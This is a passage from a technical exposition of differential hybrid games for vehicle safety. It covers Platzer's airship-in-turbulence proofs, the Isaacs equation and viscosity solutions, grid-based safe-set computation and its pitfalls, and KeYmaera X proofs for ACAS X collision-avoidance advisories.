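An error in the measured steady wind has a similar effect. If the true steady wind differs from the measured one by up to 2 metres per second, the proof can treat the difference as additional turbulence. This raises r from 5 to 7, so the airship again has to begin its manoeuvre 1,000 metres away. Choosing r requires measurements of real wind, and the calculation shows how much their accuracy matters when the propeller is only slightly stronger than the turbulence.

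### What the condition excludes unnecessarily

No better strategy exists upwind of the obstacle. Suppose the airship is between the two tangents and has not yet reached the disc. If the opponent always plays z = −y, the airship's velocity is v + (p − r)y, and its course can differ from the wind direction by at most 14.5 degrees in the example. The tangents make the same angle with the wind, so the airship cannot cross them. It keeps moving downwind between them until it reaches the disc and collides.

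The condition is too strict downwind of the obstacle. The two tangents continue past the disc and keep spreading apart, so C also excludes a long region behind the obstacle, where an airship is in no danger because the steady wind carries it away. The proof for these positions is even easier than the previous one. Let n point from the obstacle's centre toward the airship, and let the airship steer in that direction. If the airship is directly downwind, n · x grows at a rate of at least |v| + p − r, which is positive.

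Platzer's condition is therefore sufficient for safety but not necessary. A condition that is also necessary accepts every tangent for which n · v ≥ −(p − r), not just the two extreme ones. The airship is then unsafe only inside the obstacle and in the wedge between the obstacle and q. This condition has a more complicated formula, and for an airship that approaches obstacles from upwind, the simpler one excludes no safe positions.

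### Turbulence stronger than the propeller

When r is greater than p, Platzer describes the airship as "hopelessly at the mercy of the waves in the air" and, in the course slides *Game Proofs & Separations*, labels the case "hopeless turbulence". Both descriptions are right when there is no steady wind, but too pessimistic when there is a strong one.

With no steady wind, the game is equivalent to a chase, because turbulence of strength r that pushes the airship toward a fixed obstacle changes the distance between them just as an obstacle flying toward the airship at speed r would. Platzer uses his invariant rule to prove that a craft can escape a pursuer that is no faster than itself. A faster pursuer can close in at a speed of at least r − p, where p is the craft's maximum speed, so it can catch the craft from any initial distance.

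A companion rule for *differential game variants* can then be used to prove that the opponent wins. Under this rule, the opponent can reach a goal if it can always make progress toward it at some fixed minimum rate, whatever the vehicle does. Here the opponent directs the wind straight toward the obstacle's centre, so |x|² shrinks at a rate of at least 2c(r − p) outside the obstacle. Applying the same argument to a slightly smaller disc shows that the vehicle collides with the obstacle rather than just touching it.

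In a steady wind, the argument for an airship directly downwind of the obstacle still works when r exceeds p, because it needs only |v| + p − r ≥ 0. Such an airship can't choose where it goes, but the wind carries it away from the obstacle faster than the turbulence can bring it back. The opponent can force a collision from everywhere only when r > p + |v|.

With p = 0.75, a steady wind of 1 and an obstacle of radius 1, the unsafe positions outside the obstacle change with r as follows.

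| Turbulence bound r | Net authority p − r | Unsafe positions outside the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | a wedge upwind, ending 1.3 radii from the centre |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | a wedge upwind, ending 2 radii from the centre |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | a wedge upwind, ending 4 radii from the centre |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | a wedge upwind, ending 20 radii from the centre |
| 0.75 | 0 | an endless strip upwind, as wide as the obstacle |
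| 1 | −0.25 | an endless region upwind that widens with distance |
| more than 1.75 | less than −1 | everywhere |

At r = 1, the unsafe region extends about 27 radii to either side of the centre line at a distance of 100 radii upwind. An airship coming from upwind would need to know about the obstacle very early, so Platzer's verdict is fair for practical purposes. But the change at r = p is less abrupt than his three cases suggest, because the safe distance may exceed the airship's detection range long before r reaches p.

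Some real vehicles face disturbances larger than their control authority. *Stranding Risk for Underactuated Vessels in Complex Ocean Currents* (2023) studies vessels that steer by riding ocean currents. Their engines add only 0.1 metres per second, while the typical error in the current forecast is 0.2. The researchers conclude that navigation cannot be robust against an error of that size. Their method treats the forecast as correct and corrects the course often. It recomputes the plan with each day's forecast and uses the plan to choose a new thrust at short intervals, for example every 10 minutes. This reduces the effect of forecast errors but gives no guarantee against the worst case. A worst-case proof would need a bound higher than 0.2, because that figure is a root-mean-square error, a kind of average, and the actual error is sometimes larger.

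### New obstacles and new winds

So far the airship has faced one obstacle in one steady wind. Platzer's theorem covers a whole course of them:

c > 0 ∧ |x − o|² ≥ c² → [(v := ∗; o := ∗; c := ∗; ?C; x′ = v + py + rz &ᵈ y ∈ B & z ∈ B)∗] |x − o|² ≥ c²

Here o is the centre of the current obstacle and B is the set of arrows of length at most 1. The rounds work as in the drone's game with changing obstacles, except for two changes. The opponent also picks each obstacle's radius, and the test is C, measured from o instead of the origin.

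The proof needs a *loop invariant*, a condition that holds again at the end of each round. Platzer uses C together with c > 0 and 0 ≤ r < p ≤ |v| + r. If the opponent plays no rounds, the airship is safe because the formula assumes that it starts outside the obstacle. In each round, the test guarantees that C holds when the flight begins, even if the previous obstacle was somewhere else. The proof for a single obstacle then shows that C still holds when the flight ends, and C implies that the airship is outside the obstacle. The same argument applies to every round, so the airship is safe however many rounds the opponent plays.

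The restriction p ≤ |v| + r excludes steady winds weak enough for the airship to resist. In those winds the point q would lie inside the obstacle, so there would be no tangents to draw. Platzer notes that one can drop the restriction by treating weak winds as a separate case, which the simpler proof covers.

Test C is a second assumption about the weather, in addition to r. Suppose the airship is level with the obstacle, 3 radii to one side of its centre, and the steady wind of strength 1 blows past them. The airship is safe. If the wind suddenly turns by 90 degrees and blows from the airship toward the obstacle, the airship is 3 radii upwind, inside a danger zone that extends to 4 radii. The theorem does not cover this flight, because the opponent's choice of wind fails the test. An operator who expects the wind to turn without warning has to rule out such positions another way, for instance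 by staying at least 4 radii from every obstacle.

Because C is stricter than necessary, the theorem also does not cover some harmless wind changes. If the airship is 5 radii upwind of the obstacle and the wind reverses, the airship is now directly downwind and the obstacle is no longer a threat, but C is false there. Accepting more tangents in the test, as described above, would extend the theorem to this case.

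Platzer's drawing of such a course shows one possible flight through several wind fields, all stronger than the propeller. The airship stays outside the danger zones of the earlier obstacles but ends inside the danger zone of another. It has not hit anything by the end of the drawing, but the opponent's best response would lead to a collision.

### What the airship model omits

Like the drone's equation, the airship's model ignores inertia. Including inertia makes velocity part of the state, and the safety condition then needs a term that grows with the square of the speed, like the one for braking. The tangent proof does not provide such a term.

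The model also has no reaction delay. Platzer and Quesel show how much a delay can add for trains. Suppose that a controller makes decisions only once every ε seconds, and that until its next decision the train may be accelerating at its maximum rate A. The distance at which the train must start braking is then at least

(v² − d²)/(2(b − u)) + ((A + u)/(b − u) + 1) × ((A + u)ε²/2 + εv).

The disturbance appears twice in the second term because it adds to the acceleration before the brakes come on and weakens the brakes afterwards. For a stop from 10 metres per second with b = 3, A = 1 and a delay of one second, the total is 31 metres without disturbance, 47 metres with u = 1 and 96 metres with u = 2. The delay accounts for 14, 22 and 46 metres of these totals, respectively. A slow computer therefore adds the most distance when the disturbance is close to the vehicle's limits.

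During a pure delay, before the airship reacts to a new obstacle, its propeller may be pointing the wrong way. In the worst case, the airship then approaches the tangent at a speed of (p − r) + p + r = 2p. With a propeller speed of 7.5 metres per second and a delay of 2 seconds, it loses up to 30 metres. The test for new obstacles should therefore use a radius of 80 metres instead of 50. This moves the apex from 200 to 320 metres when the turbulence bound is 5 metres per second, and from 1,000 to 1,600 metres when it is 7.

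A propeller may also deliver less thrust than the designer expects. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* models a robot that accelerates on good ground but may have to brake on a slippery patch. The proof assumes that the brakes always retain some known fraction of their power and uses that fraction to calculate the safety distance. If the fraction is one half, the stopping distance doubles. The airship is more sensitive to lost power because only its net authority counts. With p = 0.75 and r = 0.5, losing 20% of the thrust moves the apex from 4 radii to 10, and losing one third leaves no net authority.

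The obstacles in the airship model are stationary. An obstacle that drifts unpredictably at a speed of up to V would change its distance from the airship just as extra turbulence would, so replacing r with r + V accounts for this motion. The ground-robot proofs likewise add the distance that an obstacle could travel before the robot has stopped. But they guarantee only that the robot will not hit anything while it is moving, so something else may still run into it after it has stopped.

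Platzer assumes that obstacles are far enough apart for the airship to deal with one at a time. This assumption is hard to remove, because an airship that can avoid each obstacle separately may not be able to avoid both. For example, two obstacles of radius 1 whose centres are 1.8 apart across the wind overlap and leave no gap. With p = 0.75, r = 0.5 and a steady wind of 1, an airship 6 radii upwind of the point midway between them could avoid either one alone by passing on its inner side. It cannot avoid both, because each obstacle blocks the inner side of the other. To get around the pair, it would have to start about 7.5 radii away.

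The ground robots can handle any number of obstacles, because braking is a safe response to all of them at once. A robot may accelerate only if it has the safety distance to every obstacle, and it may brake at any time. An airship in a wind stronger than its propeller has no equivalent of braking, so a proof for several obstacles has to show that a route between or around them exists.

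## The Isaacs equation: why the proof rule is sound and how safe sets are computed

The airship proof uses the Isaacs equation to turn an inequality at each position into a conclusion about whole flights. Engineers also solve the equation numerically to find safe sets for vehicles whose safety condition nobody can guess.

### The value of a game

Every state x has a score g(x) that is positive if the vehicle is safe and negative if it has crashed. For the drone between two walls 20 metres apart, x is its position relative to the middle, and a natural score is 10 − |x|, the distance to the nearer wall.

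Suppose for now that the game ends at a fixed time T and that only the final score counts. The *value* V(t, x) is the final score that results if both players play optimally from state x at time t and the wind moves second:

V(t, x) = min over β of max over y of g(state at time T),

where β is a nonanticipative wind strategy and y is the vehicle's control. (Strictly, these are an infimum and a supremum, since a best choice may not exist.) Platzer calls this the lower value. The upper value, in which the vehicle moves second, is never smaller, and the two are equal if Isaacs' condition holds.

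The drone's rotors contribute up to 3 metres per second and the wind up to 2, so the drone can always approach the middle at 1 metre per second. With τ seconds left, its value is 10 − |x| + τ or 10, whichever is smaller. If the wind could reach 4 metres per second, it could push the drone away from the middle at 1 metre per second, and the value would be 10 − |x| − τ. Even a drone in the middle would then have a negative value in any game longer than 10 seconds.

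### One small time step

Suppose the players play for a short time σ and then continue optimally. Splitting the game in this way does not change its value. The state moves by about σ f(x, y, z) during the step, so

V(t, x) ≈ max over y of min over z of V(t + σ, x + σ f(x, y, z)).

If V is smooth, the value on the right is roughly V(t, x) + σ(V_t + f · DV). Here V_t is the rate at which V changes with time for a fixed state, and DV is its gradient, the list of its slopes in each direction of the state. Subtracting V(t, x) from both sides, dividing by σ and letting σ shrink to zero gives the *Isaacs equation*:

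V_t + max over y of min over z of f(x, y, z) · DV = 0, with V(T, x) = g(x).

The value stays constant along a flight if both players play optimally. Solving the equation backward in time gives the values at the start of the game from the known scores at the end.

For the drone, f · DV is (y + z)V_x, where V_x is the slope of V in x. The vehicle can raise this product by 3|V_x| and the wind can lower it by 2|V_x|, so the equation is V_t + |V_x| = 0. For the airship it is

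V_t + v · DV + (p − r)|DV| = 0.

The propeller and the turbulence appear in the equation only through the net authority p − r, so the length of the airship's danger zone depends only on that difference.

### Why the value has kinks

The derivation assumes that V has a slope everywhere, but V usually lacks one at some points. In a wind of up to 4 metres per second, for example, the graph of 10 − |x| − τ has a sharp peak in the middle of the corridor. The worst-case wind pushes the drone toward the nearer wall, so its direction switches at the peak. Kinks like this are common where a player's best plan switches.

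One might require the equation to hold only where V has a slope. But then wrong solutions pass as well. In the weaker wind, the function

W = 10 − |x| + τ

satisfies V_t + |V_x| = 0 everywhere except at x = 0, and it has the right final scores. Yet for a drone in the middle with 5 seconds left, W is 15, and no position in the corridor scores more than 10.

Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions solved this problem in 1983 with the *viscosity solution*. At a kink, where the graph has no slope, the definition uses the slopes of flat surfaces that touch the graph there without crossing it. With a surface's slopes inserted, the left side of the equation must be at least zero if the surface touches from above and at most zero if it touches from below.

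W fails this test at its peak, where a surface that is level in x touches the graph from above. The surface's slope in time is −1, because W falls by 1 each second as the time left runs out, so the left side is −1 + 0, which is negative. The drone could make up for the fall only by moving to a higher point, and at the peak there isn't one. The value in the stronger wind passes the test. Its equation is V_t − |V_x| = 0, and the surfaces that touch its peak from above have slope 1 in time and slopes between −1 and 1 in x, so the left side is never negative.

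The name "viscosity solution" comes from an older way to pick out the right solution, by adding a small smoothing term to the equation, similar to friction in a fluid, and letting that term shrink to zero.

Isaacs arrived at his equation by intuition, and only decades later, in 1984, did Lawrence Evans and Panagiotis Souganidis prove that it describes the games he meant. They showed that, under mild conditions, the value is the equation's only bounded and uniformly continuous viscosity solution. Platzer's simplified proof makes the small time step rigorous. If the inequality for a touching surface failed by θ, one player could use a suitable input for a short time σ and gain at least σθ/2 more than optimal play allows.

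### From a local check to a whole flight

The invariant rule follows from a comparison between the invariant and the value. Take a condition e > 0 and use e itself as the final score. Since e depends only on the state, its rate of change with time for a fixed state is zero. The rule assumes that in every state the vehicle has an input y that keeps e from falling, whatever z the wind chooses:

max over y of min over z of f(x, y, z) · De ≥ 0.

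So if e replaces V, the left side of the Isaacs equation is at least zero everywhere, which makes e a *subsolution*. By a standard comparison theorem, a subsolution that does not exceed V at the end of the game cannot exceed it earlier. Since e equals V at the final time T, e is a lower bound on V at all earlier times. If e is positive at the start, V is positive too, and the vehicle has a winning strategy.

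For the airship's tangent condition, the left side is n · v + p − r, the same quantity that had to be non-negative in the worked proof.

The argument works for every T, and e does not depend on T, so the vehicle is safe in flights of any finite length. The proof does not require solving the equation.

So far only the final score counts, so a drone that passed through a wall and came back would win. Platzer fixes this with a technique from Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), *A time-dependent Hamilton-Jacobi formulation of reachable sets for continuous dynamic games*. The wind also controls an input c between 0 and 1 that multiplies the drone's velocity. As soon as the drone touches a wall, the wind can set c = 0 and keep the drone there until time T.

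The wind also freezes the game whenever motion would help the vehicle. The second term of the Isaacs equation therefore becomes the smaller of zero and its old value. An invariant that passes the old test also passes the new one, because the smaller of zero and a non-negative number is zero. For the drone in the weaker wind, the value of the frozen game is its current distance from the nearer wall, however much time is left, because the drone can always keep that distance and the wind can stop the game before the distance grows.

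The proof also shows why the rule requires a single input that works for several conditions at once. Staying between the walls means keeping both 10 − x and 10 + x positive. The smaller of the two has a kink at x = 0, where the surfaces that touch it from above have slopes that are weighted averages of the two original slopes. An input that keeps both expressions from falling also keeps every weighted average of them from falling.

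But in the corridor no such input exists, because one expression rises exactly when the other falls. The rule therefore cannot prove the drone safe using these two expressions, even though the drone is safe. It can do so using the single condition 100 − x² > 0, which describes the same corridor. The expression 100 − x² changes at the rate −2x(y + z), and flying toward the middle at full power keeps this rate at or above zero. Whether the rule can prove a set safe can therefore depend on how the set is described.

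For the companion rule, which is used to prove that the wind can force a collision, Platzer adds ε/2 times the time left, where ε is a minimum rate at which the wind can make progress toward its goal. The sum is still a lower bound on the wind's value, so a wind that starts a distance D short of its goal wins any game it makes longer than 2D/ε.

### When the margin is exactly zero

The proof above ends with a positive value. A value of exactly zero is less informative, because it means that the vehicle can bring the final score arbitrarily close to zero but may not be able to reach it.

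This matters for conditions that include their boundary, such as e ≥ 0. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin stated that the vehicle can achieve such a condition whenever the value is at least zero. In their paper, Platzer found the circular step mentioned earlier, a set of choices that depended on one another.

He then gave a new proof of the statement (Lemma 10 in his preprint and Lemma 5.5 in the 2017 journal version, with essentially the same argument). An intermediate step in the proof is the much stronger claim that whenever the value is at least zero, the vehicle has one fixed schedule that works against every wind. The drone between two walls is a counterexample to this claim. With 6 seconds left, its value in the middle is 10, yet no fixed schedule can keep it off both walls for that long. The mistake is treating every measurable response to the vehicle's control as nonanticipative, including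 responses that depend on what the vehicle will do later.

The 2026 counterexample by Hirsch and colleagues, described earlier, shows that the lemma itself is false, so no other proof of it can work. The same kind of game also shows that the invariant rule is unsound for conditions of the form e ≥ 0. Let x′ = y + z with both inputs between −1 and 1, and let e = −x², so that e ≥ 0 only at x = 0. The rate of change of e is −2x(y + z). If the vehicle moves toward zero at full speed, this rate is never negative, and at x = 0 it is zero whatever the players do. The rule's assumption therefore holds in every state, and the rule implies that a vehicle starting at zero can stay there, but the wind can drive it away as in that counterexample.

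The repair is to apply the rule for strict conditions to e + ε > 0, where ε is a small positive number. Adding a constant does not alter any rate of change, so the check is the same as before. It shows that a vehicle starting with e ≥ 0 can keep e above −ε, for any ε the designer chooses. In practice, this means adding a millimetre to the obstacle's radius.

The airship theorem holds even without this repair. Its proof gives an explicit steering direction, so we can calculate directly that the distance from the tangent never becomes negative.

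The Symbolaris page *Differential Game Logic for Hybrid Games*, which lists publications on the logic, links to errata for three of Platzer's other works but none for this article.

### Solving the equation on a grid

For many vehicles, nobody knows a suitable e, and the alternative is to compute V itself. The usual method stores V at the points of a regular grid in the space of states, starts from the final scores, and uses the Isaacs equation to step backward in time. The states where V ends up negative are those from which the wind can force a crash within the time computed. They form the *backward reachable set*, and the remaining states form the safe set. The boundary between the two sets is the contour where V = 0, so researchers call the procedure a *level-set* method.

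At each step the program has to estimate slopes from neighbouring grid points. A simple scheme, named after Lax and Friedrichs, averages the slopes on the two sides of a point and adds a smoothing term that keeps errors from growing. For a drone whose rotors are 1 metre per second weaker than the wind, one step of length σ is

new V = V + σ(−|average slope| + ½(right slope − left slope)).

A small example shows what can go wrong. The drone moves along a line, and a cable with a radius of 40 centimetres crosses its path at x = 0. The score is |x| − 0.4. Since the wind is stronger than the rotors, it can eventually force a collision from anywhere. The grid points are 1 metre apart, and each step lasts half a second. Two steps give the following values.

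| Distance from the cable's centre | Final score | Computed value, 1 second left | True value, 1 second left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 1 m | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 2 m | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 m | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Every computed value is positive, so the cable does not appear in the result. Taking more steps does not correct this, because the smallest computed value stays at 0.1. The drone is not safe anywhere, but a designer who trusted the result would conclude that it is safe everywhere.

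The smoothing term causes this because it lowers peaks and fills in valleys, and an obstacle is a valley in the score. With points 10 centimetres apart and time steps of a twentieth of a second, the computed value at the cable's centre settles at −0.35, close to the true −0.4, so the cable shows up as a danger again. A competent engineer would not choose the coarse grid for such a thin obstacle, but in a problem with six variables it is much harder to see which features are too small for the grid.

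### Two aircraft, and the price of more variables

The main example of Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin is a game between two aircraft at the same altitude. One tries to cause a collision and the other to avoid it. Both fly at a constant speed v and can only turn. Seen from the evading aircraft, the state consists of three numbers: the other aircraft's position ahead (x₁) and to the side (x₂), and the angle ψ between their headings. If a and b are the turn rates of the evader and the pursuer, then

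x₁′ = −v + v cos ψ + a x₂
x₂′ = v sin ψ − a x₁
ψ′ = b − a.

The opponent here is another aircraft instead of the wind, but it enters the Isaacs equation in the same way. Each pilot's turn rate is multiplied by a single number in the equation, so the pilot's best choice is nearly always to turn as sharply as possible to the left or right. The computed slopes determine the direction.

With 100 grid points per axis, this game needs 100³, or one million, values. A game with six variables needs 10¹² values, which take up 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each. A computer that updates 100 million points per second would need almost three hours for a single time step, and a computation may need hundreds of steps. Halving the spacing in six dimensions multiplies the number of points by 64 and doubles the number of time steps, so the work grows by a factor of 128. A full model of a quadrotor has twelve variables,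 which is far too many for any computer to handle at this resolution.

Modeling realistic wind takes a lot of computation for the same reason. On a grid with 100 points per axis, the two variables that Botkin and colleagues added to make the wind change gradually would multiply the number of points by 10,000.

### Landing in gusts: fewer variables

Some games have fewer variables than they appear to. Consider an aircraft on its final approach, whose pilot wants to cross the start of the runway at the right height. Let h be the height error and v the aircraft's vertical speed relative to the air. The pilot controls the vertical acceleration y, up to a limit A, and vertical gusts z add up to w to the vertical speed:

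h′ = v + z, v′ = y.

With τ seconds to go, the only number that matters is the height error the aircraft would have at the runway if the pilot and the wind both did nothing from now on. This predicted error is m = h + vτ, and it changes at the rate

m′ = τy + z.

The game now has one variable instead of two, and its net authority is Aτ − w. The pilot's influence shrinks as the runway approaches, because a late correction has little time to take effect. During the last w/A seconds the gusts are stronger. Adding up their advantage over that time gives an error of

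w² / (2A),

which no controller can guarantee to beat. Suppose the aircraft can accelerate vertically at 2 metres per second squared and the gusts reach 4 metres per second. The wind then has the upper hand for the last 2 seconds and can force an error of 4 metres. With gusts of 6 metres per second, the error is 9 metres.

The reduction works whenever the equations of motion are linear and the final score depends on only a few quantities. Researchers used it in the 1990s to study landings in windshear. Computers at the time could handle games with two variables but not with the dozen or so that describe an airliner. The linear equations hold only near the planned descent, so the guarantee covers only the simplified model of the aircraft.

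### Tracking a simple plan

Another approach, called FaSTrack (short for "fast and safe tracking"), solves a game whose state doesn't include the obstacles. A fast planning program draws a path for an idealised vehicle, and the real vehicle tries to follow it. Before the flight, engineers solve a game in which the opponent controls both the wind and the planner, and tries to drive the real vehicle as far as possible from the planned position. The largest distance the opponent can force is the *tracking error bound*. During the flight, the planner expands every obstacle by that distance, and the vehicle looks up its best response in a stored table.

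A one-dimensional example shows how the bound depends on the wind. The planned position moves at up to 1 metre per second and can change direction instantly. The wind can carry the drone at up to 2 metres per second, so together these motions can separate the drone from its planned position at up to 3 metres per second. The drone can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared in either direction.

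Suppose the opponent pushes steadily to the right. To stop the error from growing, the drone has to build up a speed of 3 metres per second to the left. The opponent then reverses. The error now changes at 6 metres per second, and the drone needs 2 seconds to bring that rate to zero, during which the error shifts by 6 metres. Any band that the drone can stay in must therefore be at least 6 metres wide, or 3 metres to each side of the plan. Solving the game shows that 3 metres to each side is also enough.

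In general the bound is D²/A, where D is the sum of the wind speed and the planner's speed and A is the drone's acceleration. If the wind limit rises from 2 to 3 metres per second, the bound grows from 3 to 5.3 metres. If the planner slows to half a metre per second in the original wind, the bound shrinks to 2.1 metres. An operator can therefore slow the planner to reduce the clearance needed in a narrow passage.

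The bound holds for any path within the planner's speed limit, so engineers need to compute it only once, even if the drone discovers the obstacles in flight. But the bound can be larger than necessary, because the game assumes that the planner reverses at the worst possible moments, which would serve no purpose in real planning.

### Small games during the flight

A vehicle can also solve a small game around its current state and repeat this as it moves. A delivery drone, for example, could consider the effects of gusts only over the next stretch of its route. Its computer could cover the surrounding states with a coarse grid, predict the effect of each control input and each gust over a short step, and search for a strategy that gets the drone to the far side of the region without touching an obstacle.

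If the program rounds states and inputs to whole numbers, the game becomes finite, and an exhaustive search can determine who wins. In six dimensions, the game has 64 million states with 20 cells per axis, compared with 10¹² with 100 cells per axis.

The guarantee then covers only the finite game. To extend it to the drone, a designer has to treat the rounding and the error in each predicted step as additional disturbance. A drone that wins one game may also leave the region at a speed from which it cannot win the next, so each game's goal should contain only states from which the following game is winnable. If the search takes longer than planned, the drone needs a safe fallback manoeuvre, but there may be no such manoeuvre when the wind is stronger than its rotors can counter.

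### How far to trust a computed safe set

Platzer objects to using numerical solutions as proofs because their error is unbounded, so a computed value may have the wrong sign. They also cover only a fixed time limit T, while an invariant covers every T. He raises a similar objection to algorithms based on viability theory, a geometric approach to the same games. These algorithms converge to the right answer only in the limit, and their results are consistent at the grid points but have no error bound between those points.

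The first objection is too strong mathematically. For simple schemes such as the one above, mathematicians have proved that the error is at most a constant times the square root of the grid spacing. The cable example is consistent with this bound, since its error fell from 0.5 to 0.05 when the spacing fell from 1 metre to 10 centimetres. But the guarantee is weak. The constant depends on the vehicle and the length of the game, and it can be large. Halving the guaranteed error requires a grid four times as fine, which in six dimensions means 4,096 times as many points. The theorem also does not cover the more accurate schemes that engineers often prefer, or rounding errors and programming mistakes. A typical computed safe set therefore comes without an error bound.

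The usual answer to the second objection is to keep computing until V stops changing. In the frozen game, V can only fall as the time limit grows. If a further step leaves it exactly the same everywhere, later steps will too, and the result holds for flights of any length. In practice, programs stop when the change falls below some tolerance, even though V may still be changing. Suppose the rotors can move the vehicle at up to 3 metres per second and the wind can push it at up to 3.001. The danger zone around an obstacle then grows by a millimetre per second. With steps of a tenth of a second, the zone grows by only a tenth of a millimetre per step, so a program might well stop, although the zone grows by 3.6 metres in an hour.

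Engineers also add a safety margin by accepting only states whose value exceeds some positive number. In the cable example, a margin of half a metre would have been enough, because the drone's computed value near the cable was only 0.1. But a margin helps only if it is larger than the error, and without a bound on the error, engineers have to choose the margin by judgement. Comparing results on two grids is a sensible test. If they differ by a centimetre, a margin of 10 centimetres is probably safe, although both grids could miss the same thin obstacle.

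The two methods can be combined by using a grid computation to estimate where the safe set ends, which is the hard part of finding an invariant. An engineer can then fit a formula to the computed boundary, move it slightly inward and check it with the invariant rule. If the check succeeds, the guarantee no longer depends on the grid. But the check slows as the number of variables grows, and formulas that fit the boundary closely tend to be long.

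## Machine-checked game proofs for aircraft, and the step to a running controller

The false lemma in Platzer's *Differential Hybrid Games* stayed in print for years before a counterexample appeared. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from a fixed list of rules, so it catches many such errors. In KeYmaera X, the user enters a formula like the one for the drone at the dam and applies rules that break it into simpler formulas until only statements about real numbers remain. The steps form a *tactic*, a script that anyone can rerun.

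A proof checker does not test whether its own rules are sound. KeYmaera X would accept false theorems if its core included Platzer's unsound invariant rule for conditions of the form e ≥ 0.

KeYmaera X supports hybrid games, according to Symbolaris and *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021). Quesel and Platzer's *Playing Hybrid Games with KeYmaera* had already extended its predecessor to games. It is unclear whether KeYmaera X also supports differential games, in which both inputs can vary throughout the motion, or Platzer's invariant rule for them. None of the machine-checked proofs described below uses that rule. In the aircraft proofs, the opponent instead chooses a constant acceleration and holds it for a while before choosing another, any number of times. Such steps can approximate any varying input arbitrarily closely, so the difference matters only when the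 vehicle has no margin.

### Collision avoidance as a game

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, used KeYmaera X to study encounters between two aircraft. They knew of only one earlier case study that verified a hybrid game, Quesel and Platzer's study of a robot in a factory.

ACAS X is a collision avoidance system from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and a successor to TCAS. It is a last resort when pilots and air traffic controllers have not resolved a conflict in time. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet (152 metres) of each other horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically. The forbidden zone around each aircraft is therefore shaped like a hockey puck.

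The system either gives the pilot one of 16 instructions about climb rate, called advisories, or reports that no action is necessary. A mild advisory is "do not descend", and the strongest upward one is to climb at 2,500 feet per minute or more. The FAA assumes that a pilot who follows an advisory accelerates vertically at a quarter of g or more, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

ACAS X chooses advisories from a table of scores. Its designers computed the table from a probabilistic model of encounters, with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for an unnecessary alert. The table divides a five-dimensional space of encounters into 29,212,664 regions, so a direct proof would have to consider at least half a trillion cases. Cleaveland and colleagues instead worked out which advisories are safe in which states. The proofs cover any system that issues only those advisories.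 They use symbols instead of numbers for quantities such as the pilot's acceleration, so they can apply to future versions of the table. But they do not show that the present table always issues a safe advisory.

Earlier proofs assumed the other aircraft, called the intruder, flies in a straight line at constant speed. A real intruder may turn or climb, perhaps because its pilot is trying to avoid the collision. In the game, the opponent first picks any advisory that passes a safety test. The pilot then picks a vertical acceleration of up to a_max, and the intruder picks one of up to c. Both aircraft fly for as long as the opponent chooses. The intruder can change its acceleration many times before the pilot may choose again, because ACAS X tracks an intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration.

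### Three kinds of safe advisory

In the simplest three models, an advisory counts as safe only if following it forever avoids a near collision. The test uses the path of a pilot who complies as weakly as the rules permit, accelerating at the minimum rate a_lo until the aircraft reaches the advised climb rate and then holding that rate. If this path always clears the intruder's puck, a pilot who complies more strongly clears it too.

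Suppose the two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Accelerating at a quarter of g, the aircraft reaches that rate after 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet. It is 100 feet above the intruder after 5.6 seconds. If the two are closing at 800 feet per second, the advisory is safe only when they are more than about 4,900 feet apart.

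The pilot in this game reacts immediately. The ACAS X specification lists a 5-second delay for such an advisory, and a pilot who flew level for that long would need a distance of about 8,900 feet instead. A designer who relies on the theorem therefore has to add the delay separately.

The second model lets the intruder change its climb rate, and the third lets it change how fast the aircraft approach each other horizontally, from zero up to a maximum. In the third model, the test checks every constant closing speed in that range, which also covers varying speeds because the distance closed by a given time depends only on the average speed until then. However, the intruder can't turn round and chase the other aircraft.

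If every advisory had to be safe forever, the system would have to issue strong advisories early and often, and pilots might start to ignore them. ACAS X instead often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens or reverses it if the threat grows.

The next two models therefore require an advisory to be safe only for a limited time ε. They also cap the pilot's acceleration, usually at half of g, and the relative climb rate, usually at 10,000 feet per minute. The aircraft then stays between a lowest and a highest possible path. It is safe if the lowest path passes above the intruder or the highest path passes below it.

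These two theorems have a loophole. If no safe advisory remains when the time is up, the opponent cannot pass the test and loses under the rules of the game, so this counts as a win for the pilot. The last two models close the loophole by accepting an advisory only if a follow-up advisory that is safe forever will be available at time ε. Cleaveland and colleagues call an advisory that meets this condition *safeable*.

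| Model | How long the advisory must be safe | What the intruder can change | Tactic steps | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | forever | nothing | 163 | 18 s |
| 2 | forever | climb rate | 196 | 35 s |
| 3 | forever | closing speed | 242 | 35 s |
| 4 | for time ε | nothing | 540 | 112 s |
| 5 | for time ε | climb rate | 724 | 319 s |
| 6 | for time ε, then a safe follow-up | nothing | 3,402 | 1,786 s |
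| 7 | for time ε, then a safe follow-up | climb rate | 2,782 | 1,404 s |

KeYmaera X accepted all seven proofs. The researchers had to find the safe regions and the winning strategies themselves, and split much of the arithmetic into pieces Mathematica could handle. Model 7 has a more capable intruder than Model 6, but its proof is shorter because the researchers had learned from the Model 6 proof how to organise the cases. No model lets the intruder manoeuvre both vertically and horizontally in the same encounter.

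### Why the intruder must be less agile

Let v be the rate at which the aircraft climbs relative to the intruder. If the pilot accelerates at a_o and the intruder at a_i, then

v′ = a_o − a_i.

The intruder can subtract at most c from the pilot's acceleration, just as turbulence can subtract at most r from the airship's propeller speed. To gain height at the minimum rate a_lo whatever the intruder does, the pilot must accelerate at a_lo + c. The proof of Model 2 therefore assumes that

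a_max ≥ a_lo + c.

The net authority a_max − c must be at least the acceleration that the safety test relies on. The test from Model 1 then works unchanged, because it refers only to the relative motion.

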